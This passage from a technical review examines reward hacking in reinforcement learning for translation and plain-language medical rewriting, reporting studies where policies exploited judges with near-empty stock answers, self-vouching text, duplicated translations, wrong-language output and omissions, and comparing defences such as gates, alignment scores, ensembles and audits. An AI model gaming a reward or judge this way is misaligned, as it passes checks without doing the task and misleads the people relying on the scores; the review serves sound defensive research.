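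This run used a KL penalty with β = 0.01. That should rule out a long stock sentence, but the penalty is much smaller for a phrase that often begins a normal answer. If the starting model would write the phrase and then stop in 1 of 10,000 answers, doing so every time adds a penalty of only 9.2β, or about 0.09, which is far less than the reward for doing it.

Zhao and colleagues tried ten near-empty answers on judges with five sets of questions. Agreement with people is Cohen's kappa on ordinary answers, which corrects for chance and is 1 when two raters always agree:

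| Judge | Agreement with people | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired judge) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Agreement with people on ordinary answers is a poor measure of this weakness, because ordinary answers are rarely near-empty. The larger Qwen judge agreed with people more often than the smaller one but was also much easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the policy's answer. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt cut the large judge's acceptance of near-empty answers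 from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, though only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

Asking the judges for reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the large judge's average acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the small judge's to 40.4%.

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by training it on negative examples. They had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it wrong. They then added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on the combined set. None of the ten test answers appeared in the new examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject.

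They tested the repair only on fixed answers. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that tested a similar repair in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the judge on text it had wrongly accepted cut the average number of false passes per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search still found text that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

A judge can also output its verdict without writing anything first. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one such judge, xVerify, and the average reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single policy on mathematics problems with short answers.

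### Which errors a policy finds

Some judges with high error rates do little harm in training, while others with much lower rates ruin it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this mainly to whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. Suppose a judge accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, regardless of how they are written. A correct answer then earns, on average,

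1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

more than a wrong one. One judge they cite had error rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, which leaves a difference of 0.50. The rule checker in the same comparison accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, which leaves 0.90. If the errors were random, both would still push the policy in the right direction. In one experiment, flipping the reward on 40% of questions lowered final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word drove accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

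Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that a developer can make before training. They define the *exposure* of a flaw as

exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of answers per training step, p the share of the policy's answers that have the flaw and f the share of those that the judge accepts. It is the expected number of flawed answers that earn a reward in each step.

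In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small policy to produce 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer at different rates, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the flaw they exploited first had the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 became common during training.

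Exposure also predicted exploitation for the two judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

In these experiments, the policy had learned the bad answers beforehand. Without that preparation, only 19 of 174,760 answers had any of the 14 flaws, and no run led to exploitation within 300 steps. This suggests that a hospital should worry more about common errors than empty replies. In a batch of 256 rewrites, a near-empty reply that appears once in 10,000 outputs and passes the judge 90% of the time has an exposure, or expected number accepted, of 0.02. If 5% of rewrites drop a detail and the judge accepts 40% of those, the exposure is 5.1.

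Exploitation also occurred only on problems that the policy seldom solved. In a GRPO group of eight, an accepted answer has the advantage

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. At a q of 0.2 this is 1.87, and at 0.64 it is 0.70. When most honest answers already earn the reward, an exploit gains little over them.

That should help in rewriting, where a capable policy usually passes the judge, but a side constraint adds a second incentive. If faithful rewrites score 0.6 for readability and the judge accepts 95% of them, their average reward under a hard gate is 0.57. Rewrites that omit a condition and score 0.9 get a higher average reward if the judge accepts over 63% of them.

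### Rubrics that check meaning point by point

A developer can give the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, instead of asking for one verdict. For the tablet instruction, the criteria might cover the dose, the frequency and taking the tablet with food. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, the *exploitation rate* is the share, by weight, that all three other judges rejected:

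| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of what the policy appeared to learn late in training was wrong, according to the panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving.

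The wrongly credited criteria are the best available evidence of which meaning errors such judges let through. GPT-5.4 helped sort 53,447 of them:

- In 33%, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one.
- In 21%, the answer was merely on the right topic.
- In 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made.
- In 17%, a required reason, contrast or qualifier was missing.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Most of the errors involved omissions, which learned translation metrics also penalize too little. A criterion such as "one tablet, twice daily, with food" makes the most common error more likely, and splitting it into three criteria would probably help.

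Mahmoud and colleagues separate these errors from flaws in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91).

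About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A better judge can't fix that imbalance, and a list of facts that a rewrite must keep has the same problem, because a rewrite could keep every fact and still add an invented side effect.

The panel consists of models, so these results are more direct evidence of disagreement between judges than of errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no other judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers became without the rubric. A smaller drop means the policy has absorbed more of the rubric's guidance. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them.

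*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injects eight known biases into rubric judges so that the researchers know which flaws to look for. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead tracks the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, but cautions that the stronger judge isn't ground truth.

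### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores, then used those judges to train policies. When the judges gave a score directly, every policy ended up with high rewards from its judge but poor scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither rubrics nor a KL penalty prevented it.

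Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the most successful policy trained with judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and found that it avoided the task and added text vouching for its own response. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising too. GPT-OSS-120B continued to score such outputs highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. On a different test, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Using a second judge therefore did not catch the problem, although both judges come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

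These tasks were open-ended and had no reference answer. A judge that compares a rewrite with its source has more information, but the judges that accepted near-empty answers also had a reference.

Reasoning judges have a better record in evaluating translations. At WMT in 2025, language models ranked whole systems well, and in the 2026 results a Gemini judge agreed with human raters more closely than COMET or xCOMET did. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) trains an open judge to write an assessment of accuracy, fluency and completeness before giving a score from 0 to 100. During training, the judge scores two translations of the same source. It gets no reward if it ranks them differently from the human raters. If the rankings match, it gets a larger reward the closer its scores are to theirs.

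Tan and colleagues used about 60,000 pairs in only two language combinations. They report results competitive with leading metrics and GPT-4 judges on WMT data from 2022 to 2024. They also report strong results on stress tests that include copied sources and the wrong language, both of which other scores have rewarded in training. Models also improved their translations when they revised them using Remedy-R's comments, so the comments contain useful information. One comment points out that a German translation has lost the idea of a living wage, which a single number could not show.

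This is a good argument for using judges for evaluation but a weaker one for using them as rewards, because a judge that is robust to a fixed set of bad translations has not been tested against a policy that adapts to it.

### A judge or an embedding threshold

A judge and an embedding threshold tend to fail on different changes of meaning. Frias's cosine gates accepted reversals and wrong quantities but scored faithful restatements lower. A judge can accept "a pill twice a day" for "one tablet every 12 hours", which is the main reason to use one, but it tends to credit answers that are incomplete or only roughly right. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't hold wording fixed as Frias did, so their results don't show how often a judge would miss a change to "twice weekly" in an otherwise identical sentence.

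Judges are easier to steer than encoders. An encoder doesn't follow instructions, so a sentence claiming that the rewrite preserves the meaning affects the cosine only as more text. A judge reads the policy's text in the same prompt as its own instructions and may treat part of that text as guidance. Huang and colleagues suggest that judges that write before deciding are more vulnerable, since the answer can influence what they write. xVerify's robustness supports this, but Liu and colleagues' direct-scoring judges failed at every size, so omitting the reasoning isn't enough to protect a judge.

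Stronger models have improved judges more clearly than embeddings, though unevenly. Replacing the encoder in Frias's audited guard left it no better than chance. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, a judge from 2026, accepted each of their 14 kinds of bad answer at most 1.5% of the time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same year, rejected nearly all of them but accepted one meaningless answer on 84.7% of problems.

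A stronger policy makes the judge's task harder. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. The study used fixed outputs, and a reference answer may reduce the effect. If something similar happens during training, a judge that is accurate at the start will miss a larger share of errors as the policy improves.

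For a task like the hospital's, a strong recent judge is still the better choice. The cosine thresholds that Frias tested barely separated faithful rewrites from unfaithful ones even before training. In another study in the review, judges with at least 92% accuracy improved the policy, while those at or below 81% made it worse. Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models is worth about two independent votes.

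## Which constraint designs hold up under training

Even the best judges accept some unfaithful answers, so developers usually don't rely on a score alone. They add rules, combine several scores, retrain the score as the policy changes, or limit how far training can go. The evidence for these designs ranges from human ratings of a trained policy to arguments that nobody has tested in training.

### WALAR, one repair at a time

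WALAR is a method for training translation models on text in a single language, with no reference translations. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied it to LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter language model that covers about 100 languages. They trained the model with GRPO, using the source-only version of MetricX as the reward, which ranges from −25 to 0 (best). They also trained versions without some of the safeguards, which shows what each one contributes.

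After training with MetricX alone, 92.43% of outputs were in the wrong language, up from 7.67% before training. MetricX barely penalized this error. For one French sentence meant to be translated into German, an Italian translation scored −0.35 and a French paraphrase scored −0.37, both nearly perfect.

The next version added a language gate, which scored an output −25 if a language identifier assigned it to the wrong language. MetricX scores never go below −25, so an output that fails the gate can't score higher than one that passes. The gate cut the share of wrong-language outputs to 3.96%.

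The constraint did not stop over-translation, in which the policy adds content. For an English sentence reporting that a doctor discovered extremely drug-resistant tuberculosis in a region of South Africa, one Spanish translation added that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and must be treated with special drugs. MetricX still scored it −3.11. Outputs averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the reference translations. The untrained model already averaged 83, so training didn't create all of this extra length, but BLEU fell well below its starting value.

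To discourage both additions and omissions, Liu and colleagues added a word-alignment score. An encoder compares every source word with every word of the translation, and two words form an aligned pair if they are similar enough in both directions. The score is the F1 of

precision = aligned pairs / words in the translation

recall = aligned pairs / words in the source

Added words lower precision and missing words lower recall. With this term, the average length came down to 65 tokens.

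Alignment has a weakness of its own, because a word copied from the source aligns very well with itself. A policy could therefore earn alignment credit by leaving words untranslated, and the language identifier often missed such mixed sentences. Liu and colleagues added a second tool that finds foreign segments and masks them before the language check and the alignment, so that copied words earn nothing. The complete reward is

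R = −25 if the language is wrong, and MetricX + 20 × F1 otherwise

The table gives BLEU and xCOMET scores for translation from a set of major languages and Swahili. Outputs in the wrong language get the lowest possible xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
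| MetricX and language gate | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Complete WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Reference translations | 0% | 62.0 | | |

#### Why the held-out check must differ in kind

xCOMET slightly preferred the model that over-translated (70.84 to 70.25), while BLEU clearly preferred the complete design (12.38 to 18.11). Translation into the same languages gave the same split. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have dropped the alignment term, even though xCOMET had a reference translation and played no part in the reward. It is a learned metric like MetricX, and evidently shares some of its tolerance for added content. BLEU's errors come from a different source, mainly its preference for the reference's wording.

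The best weight also depends on the evaluation metric. Liu and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 25 for the alignment term. MetricX was best at 0, xCOMET at 5 and BLEU at 20. At 25, BLEU fell from 19.71 to 16.66, so even this successful design is sensitive to its weights. They chose 20 because of BLEU, so tuning required reference translations even though training does not.

Native speakers then compared translations from the complete version of WALAR with the starting model's. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's translation in 42% of cases, saw no difference in 34%, and preferred the starting model's in about 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and about 10%. Across more than 1,400 language directions, the average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge with access to reference translations, rose from 57 to 67.

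This is good evidence that the complete design improves translation. The raters didn't see the version with only the language gate, so their ratings can't settle the disagreement between BLEU and xCOMET, though the output lengths support BLEU. Gains were also smaller for other starting models, with BLEU rising by 1.0 point for the 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma and 0.5 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 2.2 for LLaMAX.

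#### An exploit that only a small model found

In an early experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MetricX quality-estimation score alone. Every output contained the translation twice. MetricX takes the source, the translation and an optional reference as one string, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first copy perfectly.

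The 8-billion-parameter models never did this. With the same kind of reward, LLaMAX switched languages instead. A trial run on a small model can therefore reveal some flaws in a reward with little compute, but a developer can't assume that training a larger model will expose the same ones.

### Credit that can be earned only once

The alignment score might not have prevented the doubled translation. Suppose a source and its translation each have eight words, aligned one to one. Precision, recall and F1 are all 1. If the policy repeats the translation and each source word aligns with both copies, there are 16 pairs for 16 translated words and eight source words. Precision stays at 1, recall becomes 2, and F1 rises to 1.33. The published formula therefore rewards repetition, although LLaMAX didn't exploit this and the actual software may count differently. BERTScore has a milder form of the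 problem because repeating a correct phrase hardly lowers its precision.

The obvious remedy is for each part of the source to earn credit only once. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such a rule outside translation, on agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Its method, SCPO, finds useful steps in failed attempts by comparing each attempt with a successful one at the same task. A step earns partial credit only if a similarity model matches it to a step of the successful attempt that comes after every step already credited, so an agent can't earn more by repeating a step.

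Without this rule, the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent fell from 93.7% to 90.1%. This 3.6-point drop is weak evidence that the rule helps, because each version was run only three times and the full method had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Success rates fell much more in two of the six task types, including one that requires placing two objects, and rose slightly in three others.

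For rewriting, a developer would keep the limit on repeated credit but drop the requirement that matches occur in order, since a good rewrite may put "with food" first. The rule also can't make the matching more accurate. Xu and colleagues saw no clear gain in early trials on mathematics and code, which they attribute to a similarity model that can't reliably distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one. A similarity model could miss a wrong dose in a rewrite for the same reason.

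### Hard checks on numbers, names and negation

The language gate worked because a separate tool could identify the error and no other part of the reward could offset it. Developers could add similar gates for numbers, names and negation. None of the training runs described here did so, and the argument for these gates rests mainly on the errors that remain after training with other rewards.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 models on translations and then training them with reinforcement learning on the sum of five rewards: MetricX, a model that marks errors, chrF, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. Professional translators marked the errors in the models' output for 10 language pairs. The largest model beat the original Gemma 3 in seven pairs and about equaled it in the two with German as the target. It did worse from Japanese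 to English, with an error score of 13.4 against 11.6 (lower is better), because it mistranslated more names, although it made fewer errors of other types. The comparison covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so the rewards may not have caused the decline, but none of the five checked names specifically.

A useful rule has to extract the amount per dose and the number of doses per day, because comparing lists of quantities would not distinguish "Take two pills once a day" from "one tablet twice daily". It also has to treat "every 12 hours" as twice a day. Names need a list of accepted translations or spellings. Counting negation words would be a poor check, because "Do not take on an empty stomach" is close in meaning to "Take with food".

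Such rules will reject some good rewrites, as the early mathematics checkers did. They also don't check content that isn't on their list, so a rewrite with all the right numbers can pass even if it omits a warning.

### Combining several scores

An average lets a high score make up for a low one. Scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.65 average 0.85, which passes the hospital's threshold, but their minimum of 0.65 fails. With a minimum, an unfaithful rewrite has to pass every score. If 10% of unfaithful rewrites pass each of three scores and the scores' errors are independent, only 0.1% pass all three. If the errors coincide, 10% still pass. The minimum also rejects more faithful rewrites. If 5% fail each of three independent scores, 14% fail at least one.

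How much any combination helps therefore depends on whether the scores make the same errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for averages. If J scores have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the average is as reliable as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent scores. Five scores with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. The estimate that Gupta and Joshi cite, that nine judges are worth about two votes, corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

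Afrin and Shihab also bound how much an average overstates the best of K candidates. If the scores aren't too high overall and their average has an error variance of v, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v log K)

under assumptions that rule out very frequent large errors. Take scores with a standard error of 0.05 and the best of 64 candidates. The bound is 0.144 for one score, 0.123 for three scores with a correlation of 0.6, and 0.083 for three independent scores.

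Disagreement among the scores can't reveal the errors they share. If none of three scores drops when a rewrite changes "daily" to "weekly", they agree, and the bad rewrite looks safe. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that moving any amount from the shared error to the true quality leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation on the scores alone can tell the two apart. Adding one stronger judge doesn't fully solve this, because its own random errors can't be distinguished from errors the others share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside checks that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact rule and a separate judge. The correction for metric interference has the same limit.

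Experiments agree with the theory. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that combining reward models reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, because the combined models all made similar errors. Combining models that were pretrained separately helped more than combining models that differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 study of training without answer keys, using a panel of models as evaluators made the reward smoother on school mathematics. But late in training, accuracy fell while the panel's reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator.

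#### Adding word overlap

Translation developers often pair a learned metric with BLEU or chrF++, which make different kinds of errors. Yan and colleagues had earlier added BERTScore to BLEURT, which stopped the stock sentences that training on BLEURT alone produced. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on COMET or CometKiwi produced vague paraphrases or copied source words, and its BLEU score fell rapidly. Adding BLEU to the reward fixed this.

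*PEGRL* (2026), which trains a model to translate and then edit its own translation, combines CometKiwi with chrF++ or BLEU. It also gives no reward for leaving a translation unchanged if the estimated quality is below 0.95. This condition is sensible because it lets the policy leave a good translation alone without rewarding it for doing the same with a poor one.

The Tibetan experiment seems to contradict this. Adding BLEU to embedding similarity and the language check lowered the final similarity from 0.72 to 0.62. But Zhang and colleagues measured the result with the same kind of similarity they had rewarded, which favors the version trained without BLEU. They also tried a length constraint, which didn't improve the translations and lowered scores on a Chinese reading test by about 2 points. Length rules helped He and colleagues, whose policy had a length problem, so a rule is probably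 worth adding only for a failure that occurs in training.

Word overlap works much worse for training a rewriting policy. Without a human-written reference, it can only be measured against the original, so the reward encourages copying.

### Retraining the score against the policy

A score trained on the starting policy's outputs becomes less reliable as those outputs change. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, saw this when training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. Their reward model learned to prefer GPT-4o's translations to the untrained policy's, with 99.5% accuracy. During GRPO the reward rose steadily, but the policy began translating lines that didn't exist in the source. By GPT-4o's ratings, the policy's translations first caught up with GPT-4o's and then fell behind again.

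RIVAL retrains the reward model in every round. The current policy translates the source texts again, the reward model learns to tell these new translations from strong ones, and the policy then trains on the updated reward. Li and colleagues mix in some outputs from earlier rounds so the reward model can still detect old errors as it learns new ones.

GPT-4o's average rating for the subtitles rose from 3.13 before training to 3.68 after two rounds, compared with 3.46 for ordinary fine-tuning. After the third round it fell to 3.53, while the CometKiwi score still rose slightly. By GPT-4o's ratings, retraining delayed the problem but didn't remove it. Those ratings are questionable evidence, because GPT-4o also wrote the strong translations.

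To keep later rounds on course, Li and colleagues trained the reward model to predict BLEU as well. Policy training then needs no reference translation but still benefits from what the reward model has learned about matching one. They tested this on news translation rather than on subtitles. These are the results from English to Chinese:

| Reward | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
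| Preference only | BLEU | 33.34 | 31.74 | 30.14 |
| Preference only | CometKiwi | 69.64 | 70.83 | 71.91 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU | BLEU | 34.76 | 38.62 | 39.39 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU | CometKiwi | 69.12 | 69.72 | 72.60 |

Predicted BLEU clearly stabilized these runs, but whether it would have prevented the third-round decline on subtitles is unknown. Because BLEU was part of what the reward model learned, the rise in BLEU is weaker evidence than a human rating would be.

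A reward model of this type also learns to recognize strong translations by anything that distinguishes them, including style. For the hospital, retraining would work better with pairs that differ only in meaning, such as a current rewrite with the correct frequency and the same rewrite with a wrong one. It also makes sense to collect new pairs in every round, because in Frias's attempts to repair cosine gates, a correction fitted to one set of rewrites didn't transfer to another.

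### Checks that pass through a second text

#### Translating back

If a translation has kept the meaning, translating it back should recover the original. Attia and Fikri (2026) based a reward on this idea in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train NLLB, which translated English sentences into one of six languages, such as Wolof and Friulian, and back. The reward was the chrF++ match between the original English and the reconstruction, so the training needs only English text.

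Average chrF++ on the translations into the six languages rose from 34.9 to 36.5 for the 600-million-parameter model and from 37.6 to 38.2 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training on machine-made translations did about as well, at 36.2 and 38.4, but it also needs text in the target language. A round trip doesn't protect a learned metric from exploitation. When Attia and Fikri rewarded the reconstruction with BLEURT instead, the BLEURT score rose while the translations into Central Aymara collapsed.

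The larger risk is that the intermediate text can carry the information in the wrong form. If the policy leaves the English words in its "translation", reconstruction is trivial. Because the same model translates in both directions, it could also learn wording that it can decode but readers can't. Attia and Fikri watched for copying and repetition, and used separate language models to check whether the translations resembled normal text. By that measure, fluency improved in five languages and fell slightly in Bhojpuri.

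A translation can read normally and still be wrong. In one Friulian example, a speaker keeps dog treats on hand. When translated back into English, the untrained model's version mentions houses, and the trained model's version mentions dog bells.

In the hospital's case, a second model would try to reconstruct the original instruction from the plain-language rewrite. "Take one pill with food (BID)" would pass easily because BID is the medical abbreviation for twice a day, but many patients wouldn't understand it. A separate, fixed reconstruction model prevents a private code from developing between the two steps, but it doesn't keep out medical abbreviations like this one, so the developer also needs a vocabulary check on the rewrite.

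#### Answering questions from both texts

Another model can write questions about the original, answer them once from the original and once from the rewrite, and compare the answers. For example, the answers to "How often should the patient take the tablet?" would differ if the rewrite changed "daily" to "weekly". AskQE uses this approach for translation, but first translates the output back into the source language.

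Questions written only from the original can't detect information added in the rewrite, so some must be written from the rewrite. The answering model must also rely only on the text. Some judges seem to have solved questions themselves and ignored the policy's answer. Similarly, a model with medical knowledge might supply a usual dose that the rewrite omits. The wording of a question can also suggest its answer, as in "Should it be taken with food?"

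If the questions never change, a policy can learn to preserve only what they cover. Drawing new questions each time weakens this incentive, because an omission no longer raises the expected reward once the questions expose it often enough. This argument rests on incentives alone, since none of the training runs described here used a reward with newly drawn questions. The nearest evidence comes from Yu and Xiong, who counted key points to check a policy after training.

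### Limiting the training itself

A KL penalty did not stop WALAR's weakest version, which used MetricX alone, from switching to the wrong language in almost every output. The starting model already did this 7.67% of the time, so wrong-language outputs had to become only about 12 times as likely. All the runs used a penalty weight β of 0.01, so the penalty for that increase was 2.5β, or 0.025. As with copying the source, a penalty this small does little to prevent an error that the starting model already makes.

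Many developers train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) explains that switching the adapter off restores the starting model, so computing the penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model. The paper also notes that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can amplify noise, such as small differences in length.

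Stopping early limits every kind of drift. In RIVAL's subtitle run and the mathematics run with a panel of evaluators, an earlier version of the policy would have been better than the last one. But it is hard to recognize when the policy starts getting worse. In the subtitle run, a stopping rule based on GPT-4o's ratings would have ended training after the second round, while one based on CometKiwi's scores would have let it continue.

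A developer can also optimize less from the beginning. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from LLaMAX before any reinforcement learning, kept the one with the best WALAR reward and fine-tuned the model on the results. Across all the language directions they tested, this achieved 70% of the BLEU gain of full reinforcement learning, but only 36% of the xCOMET gain. Reinforcement learning may have made further changes that mainly raise scores on learned metrics. It may also have improved the wording in ways that BLEU doesn't capture.

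### Human audits

In an audit, people label outputs of the current policy during training. Labels near the threshold are the most useful for setting it, because a small change in the threshold alters which of those outputs pass. But Frias's guard scored a reversed instruction far above its threshold. An audit that samples only near the threshold would miss such an edit, so it also has to include a random sample of all outputs that pass.

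Selecting outputs on which several scores disagree may be no more efficient than selecting them at random. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work in which choosing training examples for reward models by disagreement did no better than choosing at random. Selecting by disagreement also misses errors that all the scores share.

Scores can reduce the labeling somewhat. In prediction-powered evaluation, a score covers all the outputs and people label a random few:

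estimate = average label + w × (average score of all outputs − average score of the labeled ones)

The second term corrects for a labeled sample that happens to be better or worse than the rest. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares translation metrics by their value for this purpose. With the best weight w and plenty of unlabeled outputs, a score whose correlation with the labels is ρ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ². A weak score with a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

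If reviewers find no false passes among 300 randomly chosen outputs, they can be 95% confident that the true false-pass rate is below 1%. That result applies only to the policy they tested, so they need a new sample after another few hundred updates.

### The designs compared

| Design | Failure it blocks | Failure it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language gate | Wrong language | Added or missing content | Strong: large effect in WALAR's comparison of rewards |
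| Word alignment with copied words masked | Over-translation, omissions, copied words | Wrong words that align well; possibly repetition | Good: BLEU and output length; human ratings of the complete design |
| Credit earned only once | Reward for repetition | Bad matches | Weak: a small difference in simulated household tasks |
| Checks on numbers, names and negation | Wrong doses and names | Everything outside the list | Indirect: errors that other rewards left |
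| Average of several scores | Errors specific to one score | Shared errors; one low score can be offset | Good for a reduction, and good that it is incomplete |
| Minimum of several scores | Offsetting a low score | Shared errors; more good outputs rejected | Mostly theoretical |
| Learned metric with word overlap | Vague paraphrase, stock sentences | Favors the reference's wording, or copying in rewriting tasks | Good in translation, mostly from automatic scores |
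| Retraining the score | Errors that appear as the policy changes | New errors within a round | Moderate: gains for two rounds on subtitles, then a decline |
| KL penalty | Text the starting model almost never writes | The starting model's common errors | Mixed: failed to keep WALAR's weakest version in the right language |
| Translating back | Lost content | Copied or hidden information | Moderate with chrF++; collapsed with BLEURT |
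| Questions answered from both texts | Specific changed or missing facts | Facts nobody asks about | Untested as a reward in these studies |
| Random human audits | Any error that reviewers can recognize | Rare errors, and errors that appear later | Sound statistics, but few training runs use them |
| Stopping early | Late collapse | Errors present from the start | Good in hindsight; depends on the held-out check |

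### A design for the tablet instruction

The hospital could combine several of these designs. For "Administer one tablet orally twice daily with food", a parser first records the amount, the route, the frequency and the condition about food. Pharmacists check these records before training. A rewrite passes the gate only if it meets three requirements:

1. The parser finds the same amount and frequency in the rewrite.
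2. A judge, asked about each recorded fact separately, finds all of them in the rewrite.
3. The judge finds every statement of the rewrite in the original.

The main reward is reading ease with a cap of 100, and a rewrite that fails the gate earns 0:

R = min(reading ease, 100) if the rewrite passes, and 0 otherwise

| Rewrite | Reading ease | Reward if it passes | Requirement that should stop it |
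|---|---|---|---|
| Administer one tablet by mouth twice daily with food. | 66 | 66 | None |
| Take one pill by mouth two times a day with a meal. | 110 | 100 | None |
| Take one pill with food. | 117 | 100 | 1 |
| Take two pills by mouth once a day with a meal. | 111 | 100 | 1 |
| Take one pill by mouth two times a day. | 113 | 100 | 2 |
| Take one pill by mouth two times a day with a meal. It will help you sleep. | 114 | 100 | 3 |

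The cap removes the advantage that unfaithful rewrites had over the good one, while the near-copy still earns less than the good one. If the gate accepts the good rewrite 95% of the time, "Take one pill with food" would earn more than the good rewrite once its own acceptance rate reached 89% without the cap, but only above 95% with it. A cosine threshold could still accept unfaithful rewrites more often than good ones, since Frias's guard scored most wrong quantities above faithful rewrites, so the design uses a parser and a judge instead.

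The developer also adds a KL penalty to discourage strange text. They omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards so that groups in which every rewrite earns 100 don't train the policy on noise. For each of the judge's two requirements, the answer counts as yes if the judge's probability of a yes is above a threshold.

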